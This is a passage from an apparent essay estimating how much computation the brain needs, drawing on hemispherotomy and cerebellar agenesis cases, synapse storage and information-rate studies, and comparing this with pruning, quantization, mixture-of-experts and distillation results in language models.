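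Carlsmith tried to allow for all this by assuming that matching human vision would take 10 to 1,000 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 uses, and that the task would occupy between 1% of the primary visual cortex and 10% of the whole visual cortex. His estimates for the whole brain ranged from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He says he made up many of the inputs, including one that came "out of thin air".

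The choice of task matters as much as the choice of share. One efficient program uses 300 times as many FLOPs to locate every object in a picture as EfficientNet-B2 uses to label the picture. The comparisons therefore give good evidence that labelling pictures requires little computation, but only weak evidence about how efficiently the brain sees.

### Recognition in a tenth of a second

Human visual recognition takes about 100 milliseconds to a second, and each step in the cortex takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain has time for only about ten to a hundred steps in a row. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell infers that the brain's circuits use close to the smallest possible number of steps.

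This is impressive by the standards of artificial networks. ResNet-152, for example, passes a picture through 152 layers in sequence. But a layer may do less than a step in the cortex, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable.

The 100-millisecond figure may be too low. The neuroscientist Won Mok Shim told Carlsmith that people can recognise about ten images per second, but each image could take longer than a tenth of a second if the brain starts on one before it has finished the last, as a factory does with cars. Each image could then go through more steps.

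More importantly, a computation with few sequential steps can still use many operations. A program that looked up each picture in a gigantic table of all possible pictures would need only one step. We would expect a brain made of slow parts to take few steps in a row, whether or not it wastes operations.

The time limit caps the number of operations. At 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, the whole brain has 10¹² to 10¹⁴ events in 100 milliseconds. If the visual cortex accounts for a tenth of them, it has at most 10¹¹ to 10¹³ for recognising a picture. EfficientNet-B2 uses 10⁹ FLOPs to label one. Counting each synaptic event as one FLOP, that is 100 to 10,000 times fewer operations. The visual cortex does much more in that time than choose a label, such as judging distance and movement, so some of the difference is extra work rather than waste.

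### Language

Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compared GPT-3 with a tenth of the cortex and put GPT-3 ahead by a factor of ten, but it undercounted GPT-3's computation. It counted 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for a forward and backward pass. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so the forward pass alone takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters during training, takes about twice as many as the forward pass. Byrnes allowed 0.3 seconds for a thought, which is about how long a person needs to say one word.

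The table repeats the comparison per word of fluent text. It assumes two tokens per word, although English words average about 1.3, so it overstates the models' FLOPs by about half. It also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters. The last two columns show the FLOPs that a tenth of the cortex performs in 0.3 seconds, divided by the model's FLOPs per word. Values below 1 mean the model uses more FLOPs.

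| Model and what it does | FLOPs per word | If the cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | If it runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, forward and backward | 2.1 × 10¹² | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3, forward only | 7 × 10¹¹ | 4 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forward only | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 150 | 15 |

The forward pass is the right comparison for a finished model that only has to produce text. The brain keeps learning while it talks, which is a reason to include the backward pass too. Either way, GPT-3's advantage over the brain was smaller than Byrnes thought, and GPT-3 may have had no advantage at all.

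gpt-oss-120b has a clear advantage per word, despite being much more capable than GPT-3, mainly because it leaves most of its parameters idle. The brain may do the same with much of its tissue. But models like this often write out long reasoning before they answer. If gpt-oss-120b wrote 150 words of reasoning for each word of its answer, it would use as many operations as a tenth of the cortex at the higher rate. People also think before they speak, so a fair comparison would give the model and a person the same question and count everything each does up to a correct answer.

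Byrnes's choice of a tenth of the cortex is also a guess. Counting the whole cortex would multiply the estimate for the brain by ten, and counting a hundredth would divide it by ten. The difference between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-120b doesn't depend on that choice. The newer model uses 35 times fewer FLOPs per word, so GPT-3 used far more than the minimum.

### One brain against many programs

Comparing a brain with these programs is somewhat unfair, because they are narrow and generality seems to require more computation. Stockfish can only play chess, whereas a person can play chess, recognise a friend and translate a sentence with the same brain. The language model in the first example can do far more than multiply, but it uses over a trillion times as many operations as a processor to get the same answer. The fairest comparison is therefore with another general system, and the brain's disadvantage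 there is far smaller than it is against a calculator or a chess engine.

But a collection of narrow programs needn't take much more computation than a single one. A computer has to store them all but only run the one for the task at hand. Mixture-of-experts networks do something similar within a single model. According to Drexler, this approach can increase a network's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little increase in computation. It is harder to do tasks that nobody has written a program for, or that need several abilities at once.

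Scientific research is the best example. Christiano said that science clearly makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that it wasn't clear how much better. Machines had done too little research to compare until the AI-generated proofs of October and November 2026, on matrix multiplication and 3-SAT. These were research problems that specialists had worked on for decades, rather than games that suit computers.

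If the whole brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year uses 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs on that work. A language model with 100 billion active parameters could write 36 billion tokens with the same amount of computation. If the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s instead, the model could write 360 million tokens. The model would use less computation than the researcher if it produced a year's worth of good research with fewer tokens than that.

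To apply this test to the 2026 proofs, we would need to know the size of the models and how many tokens they generated, including those in failed attempts. If the machine's total includes failed attempts, the human total should include the years that other mathematicians spent on the problem without solving it. Both totals should also include the earlier results that the proof relied on, since the machine used them too.

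## How much of the brain's activity could cognition do without?

Computation in a brain is removable if the brain could lose it without doing worse on a stated set of tasks. To find out how much computation the brain's own methods need, researchers can look for people and animals that have less tissue, fewer neurons or less energy than usual and still do the same things. A small program that plays chess well doesn't show that a person could play as well with a smaller brain, because the program uses a different method.

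Researchers can't remove parts of healthy people's brains to see whether cognition needs them, so most of the evidence comes from illness and natural variation. Even the most extreme cases can reveal only a modest amount of waste. If someone does well with half a brain, the estimate of the computation needed falls by about a factor of two, while Carlsmith's range for the whole brain spans a factor of 10,000.

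### Living with one hemisphere

The cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, has two halves, or hemispheres. When a child has severe epilepsy that starts in one hemisphere, surgeons sometimes remove that hemisphere or disconnect it from the rest of the brain. *Determinants of Functional Outcome after Pediatric Hemispherotomy* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 455 children who had this surgery at five centres. After an average of five years, 77% could walk unaided and 68% could speak, but only 8% could deliberately grasp something with the affected hand. At least 199 of the children had severe intellectual impairment.

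At another centre, the families of 115 patients answered a questionnaire. According to their answers, 70% of the patients had satisfactory spoken language, but only 42% of those over six could read satisfactorily. Five of the 24 patients over 18 had paid work.

Some people do much better. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* describes four adults with one working hemisphere, all of whom had finished high school. The three without a right hemisphere had an average IQ of 94, compared with 99 for four healthy adults. The gap was larger on perceptual tests, where they scored 84 and the healthy adults 95. UPMC's *Word and Face Recognition can be Adequately Supported with Half a Brain* (2022) reports that people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood could tell pairs of words or faces apart more than 80% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but below the scores of people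 with two hemispheres.

The best counter-explanation is that surgeons rarely remove a healthy hemisphere, so the operation may take away little that still worked. According to *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery*, they generally operate only on people who have already lost useful movement in one hand, and language has usually developed in the other hemisphere by then. The disease also makes the deficits hard to interpret, since years of seizures can damage the remaining hemisphere.

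When the operation does remove language areas, recovery is slow and incomplete. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who, between the ages of four and eight, lost the use of the left hemisphere, their main one for language. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal over three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences.

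One hemisphere can support conversation, schooling and near-average test scores in some people, especially if it takes over early in life. But it may be computing more than it would in an ordinary brain, so removing half the cerebrum doesn't necessarily remove half the computation.

A rat called R222 seems to be an even more extreme case. In *Life without a brain*, Ferris, Cai and colleagues (2019) found that fluid filled much of the space normally occupied by its cortex. The rat could still see, hear and smell, and its movement and spatial memory were normal. Despite the paper's title, R222 did have a brain, though it was thinned, compressed and malformed. Volume is a poor measure of how many neurons such a brain has lost, and the tests covered only a few of a rat's abilities.

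### People born without a cerebellum

The cerebellum contains over 50 billion neurons, more than half of the brain's total, yet a few people reach old age without one. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes an accountant and a retired mechanic whose doctors did not discover the condition until the accountant was 55 and the mechanic was 70. Leck and Pickett knew of 17 earlier cases, several in infants.

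Both adults had normal strength but lifelong problems with balance, coordination and speech. The accountant had broken bones in many falls, and doctors had diagnosed her with cerebral palsy when she was two. The mechanic's speech was very hard to understand, and his mother had taken him out of school after the fifth grade. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) reports similar movement and speech problems in a man with severe cognitive impairment and a woman with mild impairment.

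Doctors have also described a 58-year-old woman who had only tiny remnants of a cerebellum and no symptoms. But *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) says that every well-studied person born without a cerebellum had both movement and cognitive impairments. Losing the cerebellum doesn't cause paralysis or take away language, but it makes movement and speech slower, clumsier and less well timed. A test that checks only whether someone can do a task could easily miss these problems.

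The number of missing neurons also overstates the amount of missing computation, because most cells in the cerebellum have few synapses. The main exceptions are the Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) puts their number at about 28 million. Even with 200,000 synapses each, they would have about 6 × 10¹² in total, or 4% of AI Impacts' estimate for the cerebral cortex. Measured by synapses, a person without a cerebellum is missing much less of the brain's computation than a person without a hemisphere.

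### Gradual loss

People may also lose neurons as they age. Walløe and colleagues describe a study of 94 Danish brains in which the number of neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, fell by 9.5% between the ages of 18 and 93, or about one neuron per second. However, the researchers compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites two other counts that found no decline. Even if the loss is real, it may be harmful, because many mental abilities also decline with age.

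Parkinson's disease destroys a group of dopamine-releasing neurons that help control movement. Grosch, Winkler and Kohl (2016), in *Early Degeneration of Both Dopaminergic and Serotonergic Axons*, found that, in careful counts, about 30% of these cells have died when symptoms appear, although reviews often say half. But the cells' axon endings die first, and by most estimates more than half of the endings in the worst-affected area are gone by the time movement problems begin.

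This could mean that the brain has many more of these endings than it needs, or that the surviving ones work harder. Many researchers favour the second explanation, but *Levodopa treatment* gives some reasons to doubt it. Other animals may manage with less dopamine than people have, and high levels may help mainly with things like cognitive or emotional learning. If so, the early losses do cause harm, but doctors looking for tremors and stiffness wouldn't notice it.

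### Large brains and small ones

The largest normal human brains are almost twice the size of the smallest, according to *Normative brain size variation and brain shape diversity in humans*, a study in which Reardon, Seidlitz and colleagues scanned more than 3,000 people. The number of neurons varies even more, from 14.7 to 32 billion in the neocortex of the 94 Danish brains.

These differences correlate only weakly with test scores. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Other ways of analysing the data gave correlations between 0.10 and 0.37. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.28 in a single British sample of 18,426 people.

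A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24² ≈ 0.06). The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and that of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average. So we would expect a person whose brain is 10% larger than average to score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above average. Even that difference may not be caused by brain size. Men's brains are about 150 grams heavier than women's on average and have more neurons in the neocortex, but the average difference in intelligence between the sexes is very small or zero.

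The simplest conclusion is that about 15 billion neurons in the neocortex are enough for a normal life, and that people with 32 billion have more than they need for it. However, smaller brains might have more synapses per neuron or higher firing rates. Extra tissue may also be a reserve that delays decline in old age, a benefit that an IQ test at age 30 wouldn't detect.

The weak correlation doesn't mean that most of anyone's brain is idle, either. Two people could each depend on all of their neurons and get different scores mainly because those neurons are connected differently.

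### Ravens and apes

Comparisons between species involve much larger differences in brain size. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that eight hand-raised ravens performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tests of quantity, cause and effect, communication and learning from others. They did worse on some of the other tests.

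Birds' neurons are small and tightly packed, so comparing brains by weight makes the raven's achievement look more surprising than it is. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and that more of them are in the forebrain. A raven has roughly 1.2 billion neurons in the part of its forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, and a chimpanzee's cortex has around 7 billion. The chimpanzee's brain is almost 30 times heavier but has only about six times as many of the neurons that probably matter most for these tests.

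Another possible explanation is that the birds have specialised skills rather than general intelligence. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* notes that researchers have often tested each species on something it does in the wild, such as using tools or hiding food. The study therefore measured how many items crows could hold in working memory, which is useful for many tasks, and found a capacity similar to that of monkeys.

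The remaining factor of six is decent evidence that an ape's brain is larger than these tests require. A chimpanzee also has to control hands and a much bigger body, and no set of tests covers everything it can do.

### What synapses could hold and what people learn

The brain's storage may be a better place to look for waste, because the gap between what it could hold and what people seem to learn is much larger. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus and looked for pairs of synapses that connected the same axon to the same dendrite. The two synapses in each pair have had the same history of activity, so any difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

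The paired synapses differed very little in size. Sizes across the block varied about 60-fold, and Bartol's team calculated that this range included at least 26 distinguishable sizes. Since log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7, each synapse could store about 4.7 bits. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that is 59 to 590 terabytes, the same range as Olin-Ammentorp's estimate. The team found only ten suitable pairs, and synapses elsewhere in the brain may be different.

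Byrnes's estimate of what an adult has actually learned is hundreds or thousands of times lower. He first put it at 10 gigabytes at most, then raised that limit to 100 in a 2024 correction. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he pointed out that the original figure is about 0.001 bits per synapse. As a check, he calculated that a person would store 10 gigabytes by permanently recording 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seemed rather high to him.

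Much of the difference may come from how the brain is built. A synapse both stores information and does calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. A computer could store the fact once and fetch it each time. If so, the brain needs the extra synapses to calculate with the fact, even though remembering it doesn't require them.

Byrnes later decided that he had also confused the information people use with the capacity they need to learn it. He now suggests that the cortex keeps track of a huge number of unlikely ideas about the world, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Almost all are wrong, so they add nothing to what the person knows, but a brain without room for them might learn more slowly.

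### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2024 that people's behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. A very fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which makes about 10 bits per second. Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube gives a similar rate. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits, and a champion at blindfolded solving looks at the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, which makes about 12 bits per second.

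By comparison, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister present this hundred-million-fold gap as a major unsolved puzzle about the brain.

Their rate also implies that people store very little, if it limits learning as well as behaviour.

| Quantity | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 59 terabytes |
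| Byrnes's limit for learned information, revised in 2024 | about 10¹² | 100 gigabytes |
| Byrnes's original limit | about 10¹¹ | 10 gigabytes |
| 10 bits per second for 25 years | 8 × 10⁹ | 1 gigabyte |

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. Including them would make the rate much higher. To type ten characters per second, for instance, the typist must continuously adjust the muscles of the fingers, arms and back. The objection is a good one if the rate is meant to describe the whole brain, but weaker if it describes only deliberate choices.

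A bigger problem for estimates of computation is that the number of bits in an answer doesn't show how much work it took to find. A chess position usually has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys at most 5 bits, but the slowed-down Stockfish that matched Kasparov's rating still used about 10¹⁰ instructions per move. Similarly, deciding whether a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution gives a one-bit answer, however long it takes.

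Throwing away most of what the eyes take in isn't necessarily wasteful. A driver may need only one bit from a scene, such as whether a child is about to run into the road, but the brain can't know in advance which part of the scene contains that bit. So the low information rate of behaviour is compatible with a great deal of waste in the brain, but doesn't show how much there is.

### Seeing less precisely to save energy

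In 2022, Zahid Padamsey, Nathalie Rochefort and colleagues tested directly whether a mouse's brain can run on less energy. They limited the food of male mice until the animals had lost about 15% of their weight, then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. Less current flowed at the synapses than in well-fed mice, which cut the energy used there by 29%. But the neurons had also become easier to excite, so they still fired about as often.

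The saving made the neurons less precise. Their responses became more variable, and each neuron responded to a 32% wider range of line angles. The hungry mice were also worse at telling similar patterns apart, although they could still distinguish very different ones. Giving them leptin, a hormone whose level normally reflects how much fat an animal has, restored the precision.

So nearly a third of the energy used at these synapses wasn't needed to tell very different patterns apart, but it was needed when the patterns were similar. A well-fed mouse seems to use energy on precision that it can manage without when food is short.

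The result is less informative about the number of operations. The neurons fired at similar rates in hungry and well-fed mice, so a count of synaptic events would be about the same for both. The energy and precision of each event changed, but a count in FLOP/s treats these as constant.

### Work that comes from being biological

Some of the brain's activity may be necessary only because the brain is made of cells. The clearest example is compensating for slow signals. A signal that a foot has slipped takes a noticeable fraction of a second to reach the brain and produce a response, and by then the body has moved. The cerebellum seems to help by learning to predict the results of a movement, so the brain can correct the movement before the feedback arrives.

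Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes the whole cerebellum as a workaround for this delay. If that is right, a machine with fast wires could leave most of it out. This idea fits the symptoms of people born without a cerebellum, who have normal strength but poor timing and balance. But Fiez and Stoodley think the cerebellum also makes predictions that help with language tasks, such as following a conversation in a noisy bar, and helps the rest of the brain learn from few examples. Faster wires wouldn't remove the need for either function.

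Noise also makes the brain use more neurons. If several neurons carry the same signal, each with its own random error, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number. Making the signal ten times more precise therefore takes 100 times as many neurons, whereas a digital computer can get the same improvement by adding three or four binary digits to a number. The need to average out noise may be why Lynn found so much duplication among the neurons he studied. But averaging helps less when neurons make the same errors, so some of the duplication may bring little benefit even to the brain.

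The brain also has to learn some things many times over. Byrnes thinks, for example, that each patch of visual cortex learns to detect edges separately. Image-recognition networks share parameters across positions, which saves memory and training examples but not arithmetic, because the network still has to apply the parameters at every position. The brain's inability to share parameters helps explain why it has so many synapses, but not why it would need more operations to see.

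Finally, a brain has to grow from a genome far too small to describe it. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or 6.2 × 10⁹ bits. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so specifying the partner for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly 600,000 times what the genome holds.

Genes can therefore specify only general rules for wiring, and experience has to determine many of the details. As a result, the young brain makes more connections than it will keep. In a 1979 study of 21 brains, Peter Huttenlocher found that the density of synapses in part of the frontal cortex peaked at the age of one or two, about 50% above the adult average. Adults don't need those extra synapses, but a child's brain may need them to learn which ones to keep. A computer can skip this stage by copying a trained network.

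### What is the spare capacity for?

Brain capacity that a learned skill doesn't use may still be valuable for learning, reliability or repair. Each of these uses affects the comparison with machines differently.

Learning matters most, because any system that matches a person would also have to learn. Byrnes nevertheless guesses that updating unlikely ideas accounts for less than 1% of synaptic events, and that most of the rest come from running what the brain has already learned. If so, most of the brain's storage could be needed for learning, but little of its activity would be. He has no measurement to support the 1%, and if the share were much higher, less of the activity could be removed.

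An animal can't replace its brain after an injury, so it benefits from spare tissue that can take over, as a child's remaining hemisphere sometimes does when the other is lost. A machine can recover more easily by restarting its program from a saved copy. The spare neurons therefore aren't part of the minimum computation for thinking.

Missing tissue may have supported some ability that nobody tested. This objection deserves weight when there is a specific sign of impairment, like the poor timing of people without a cerebellum. Without such a sign, the objection would apply to any result, and no experiment could show that something was removable.

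### Do great mathematicians use better algorithms?

One reader of Cannell's essay thought that mathematicians such as Srinivasa Ramanujan and John von Neumann were very strong evidence for algorithms that evolution never found. The reader argued that their brains were ordinary human tissue, so they must have been running better algorithms.

Brain size explains little of the difference between people's test scores, so great mathematicians probably don't owe much of their ability to having larger brains. People can also learn much better methods without their brains changing size. For example, people who practise picturing an abacus can add long columns of numbers in their heads very quickly.

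But those are better methods for particular tasks, whereas the argument depends on a better general algorithm. Brains of the same size aren't identical hardware, and von Neumann's may have differed from other people's in its wiring or chemistry. He also had years of practice and an exceptional education.

Small advantages can also produce large differences in results. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of such proofs (0.95²⁰), while someone who gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% (0.8²⁰). The first person finishes about 31 times as many proofs, but is only slightly better at each step and may be using the same method.

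Exceptional ability in one area can also come with severe difficulties in others. Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books, needed help with everyday tasks such as getting dressed. His memory shows what a human brain can do, but it doesn't show that the same tissue could also support everything else a brain normally does.

Von Neumann's achievements show that one brain's worth of computation is enough for his kind of mathematics, and Byrnes uses him as a standard in this sense. To show that most of that computation was unnecessary, someone would have to do the same mathematics with much less of it.

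## How much of a neural network's computation can be removed?

Researchers can delete any part of a neural network, repeat every test and then put the part back, which nobody could do with a healthy brain. Most of these experiments use models with published weights, which are smaller or older than the leading models.

A network can waste resources in three ways:

- It may perform operations that the result doesn't need.
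- Its chips may stand idle while they wait for data, which wastes time and energy but adds no operations.
- Its training method may be poor. Every operation then contributes to the result, but a better-trained network would need fewer of them.

Deleting parts of a finished network can reveal only the first kind of waste.

### Deleting weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, so that a program can skip the multiplications that use them. Deleting the smallest weights works badly in language models, because a small weight can matter a lot if its input is strong. A common method called Wanda therefore scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Another method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) improved on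 both methods in *The Sparsity Whisperer* by trying to preserve the differences between a layer's outputs.

These methods delete all the chosen weights in one step. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deletes them in 32 stages and retrains the network a little after each one. The table shows its results for LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

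| Weights deleted | Perplexity, all at once (SparseGPT) | Perplexity, in stages | Average score on seven tests, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.5 | 60% |
| 70% | 28 | 11 | 49% |
| 80% | 119 | 14 | 45% |
| 90% | 1,369 | 21 | 39% |

The staged version's score of 39% is worse than it looks, because the SparseGPT version with 90% of its weights deleted scored 32% on the same tests even though it could hardly predict text. The staged version kept only about a quarter of the original model's lead over that 32%.

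Randrianantenaina's team also deleted 90% of the weights of LLaMA-2-70B, which left about 7 billion. The pruned model's perplexity was 11.7, twice that of the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the pruned model was retrained on only about 67 million tokens, while Meta trained the ordinary one on 2 trillion. Still, pruning the large model produced a much worse model of that size than training one from the start.

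The practical savings are also smaller than the share of deleted weights suggests. In a test that Randrianantenaina and colleagues cite, LLaMA-2-7B with 90% of its weights deleted ran 2.5 times as fast on a gaming graphics card and used 4.6 times less memory. The memory saving falls short of tenfold partly because the program has to record where the remaining weights are. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) argues that pruning needs at least a tenfold benefit to be worthwhile in practice. That requires deleting at least 90% of the weights, and most of the methods it tested fail at that level.

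### Deleting layers

Deleting whole layers is simpler, and the remaining network runs faster on ordinary chips. Engineers often delete layers whose output closely resembles their input, since these layers seem to do little.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) deleted a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it on answers written by the intact model. The pruned model kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63% on tasks that required it to write a solution, a program or a summary. A pruned Llama model scored 0.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Retraining on similar problems raised its score to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model.

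Harder reasoning deteriorates even more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, deleted layers from Qwen3-8B. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell gradually, but its score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, was close to zero once a tenth of the layers had been deleted.

Part of the explanation may be that errors accumulate. If the chance of getting each step right falls from 99.9% to 99%, the chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake falls from 61% to less than 1%. But Shrestha and colleagues found that arithmetic itself also suffered. They gave Llama sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors couldn't accumulate over a chain of steps. Deleting a single layer near the middle of the network still made the model substantially less accurate.

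The same kind of experiment can make those layers look useless. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that deleting a middle or late layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B barely changed the model's score on a test of common-sense sentence completion. Whether a layer counts as removable therefore depends heavily on the test, and the same is true of parts of the brain.

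### Fewer bits per weight

A language model normally stores each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization replaces that number with one of a few allowed values (16 for 4 bits, 8 for 3 bits) and gives each group of weights a shared scale that sets the range those values cover. The network still performs the same number of operations, but the chip fetches less data and can sometimes use simpler arithmetic.

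Four bits per weight are nearly enough to preserve a model's performance. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested small reasoning models and found that 4-bit weights lowered their average scores by about one percentage point, while 3-bit weights could lower them by three or more. Four bits is close to the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol's team estimated from the sizes of synapses in a rat.

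Going much lower removes some abilities and leaves others almost intact. *ThinkBit* (2026) compared the original Qwen3-1.7B with a version that uses about one bit per parameter:

| Test | Score with 16 bits | Score with about 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 41.5 | 37.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.5 | 41.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.6 | 43.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.2 | 28.7 |
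| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 41.4 | 0.7 |

Some of the loss comes from the compression method. *ThinkBit* used at most 2.6 bits per parameter, with extra training on reasoning, and its version of the same model scored 73.0 on MATH-500. A competing version with three allowed values per weight scored 46.4. But the *ThinkBit* version still scored only 12.3 on AIME.

### Activating part of the network

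Mixture-of-experts models save computation without deleting any parameters. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For example, gpt-oss-120b uses about 4% of its parameters for any one token.

Other tokens use the other 96%, so they aren't waste. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) deleted experts from Qwen3-30B. The model kept 93.6% of its performance on text-generation tasks after losing a quarter of its experts, but only 70.3% after losing half. Even rarely used experts can be important. *REAP the Experts* (2025) deleted half the experts in the much larger Kimi-K2. The average score was 0.44 when it deleted the experts that the router chose least often, and 0.64 when it also considered how much each expert contributed when active.

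A model that uses 4% of its 117 billion parameters is less than 25 times as efficient as a dense model of the same ability, because the dense model would need far fewer than 117 billion parameters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates from earlier studies that mixture-of-experts designs roughly halve the computation needed to train a model to a given standard.

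Ordinary dense models can also skip some of their computation. Many units produce an output close to zero for any given token, and a program can ignore those outputs and the multiplications that depend on them. *Prox* (2026) cites a finding that ignoring 79% of these outputs left Gemma-3-12B with about 99% of its average test accuracy. However, *Prox* also found that skipping outputs greatly increased this model's perplexity, which means it became worse at predicting text in a way the accuracy tests did not detect.

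### Training a small model on a large one

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. The large model can supply a probability for every possible next token, whereas ordinary training text shows only the token that came next. From these probabilities, the small model can learn which alternatives were also reasonable. Another approach is to train the small model on answers or reasoning that the large one wrote.

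According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much computation as training the teacher. The method requires a trained teacher, and the 3% doesn't include the computation used to train it.

More recent results for reasoning are less impressive. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B by deleting half the layers of a larger model and then distilling the original into the remainder with about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it, the smaller model kept 49% of the original's performance on school mathematics and 34% on a programming test. They treat this as only suggestive, because Nvidia removed a larger share of the layers, chose them differently and used different training data.

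*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared several compressed models with their originals. It found that pruning and distillation reduced the computation per token but usually produced models that were less capable for their size than the originals.

### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token takes another pass through the network. Writing half as many tokens roughly halves the computation, so shortening the reasoning is an obvious way to reduce it.

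Longer reasoning usually improves a model's answers. Scores on mathematics tests tend to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling adds a similar number of points. If a doubling adds five points, cutting the reasoning from 8,000 tokens to 1,000 removes seven-eighths of the computation and lowers the score by 15 points. Whether those 7,000 tokens were wasted depends on how high a score is needed.

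Some of the tokens a model generates are useless. One of the pruned models that Wang and colleagues tested found the correct prime number, 17, but then kept repeating the same statement about it and never finished the problem. Models with low-bit weights also get stuck repeating themselves. *Right On Q* (2026) retrained a 2-bit version of Qwen3-4B on text the model had generated itself. The retrained model scored 47% on a programming test, compared with 28% for the best earlier method, and its average response was more than a fifth shorter. Full-precision models almost never got stuck like this in the same experiments, so much of what the retraining removed was waste that compression had introduced.

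### Chips waiting for data

Chips rarely perform close to their rated number of FLOP/s. Training a large language model typically uses 30 to 50% of the peak. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s. The rest of the time goes to things like moving numbers between memory and processors, exchanging results between chips and waiting for the slowest chip.

The share can be far lower when a model generates text. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP/s, but it can read only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its main memory. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and a dense model performs two FLOPs with it for each token. With a single request, the chip can therefore perform at most 3.35 × 10¹² useful FLOP/s, or about 0.3% of its peak.

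Yang and Armour's measurements fit this calculation. Their eight-chip server ran a 70-billion-parameter model at nearly 100 tokens per second, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 0.2% of the server's peak.

Batching raises the share of its peak compute that a chip uses, roughly in proportion to the number of requests. A batch of 32 requests could use up to 11% of the peak and a batch of 64 up to 21%, while full use would take about 300. Processing a long prompt is also much more efficient than generating the answer, because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens together.

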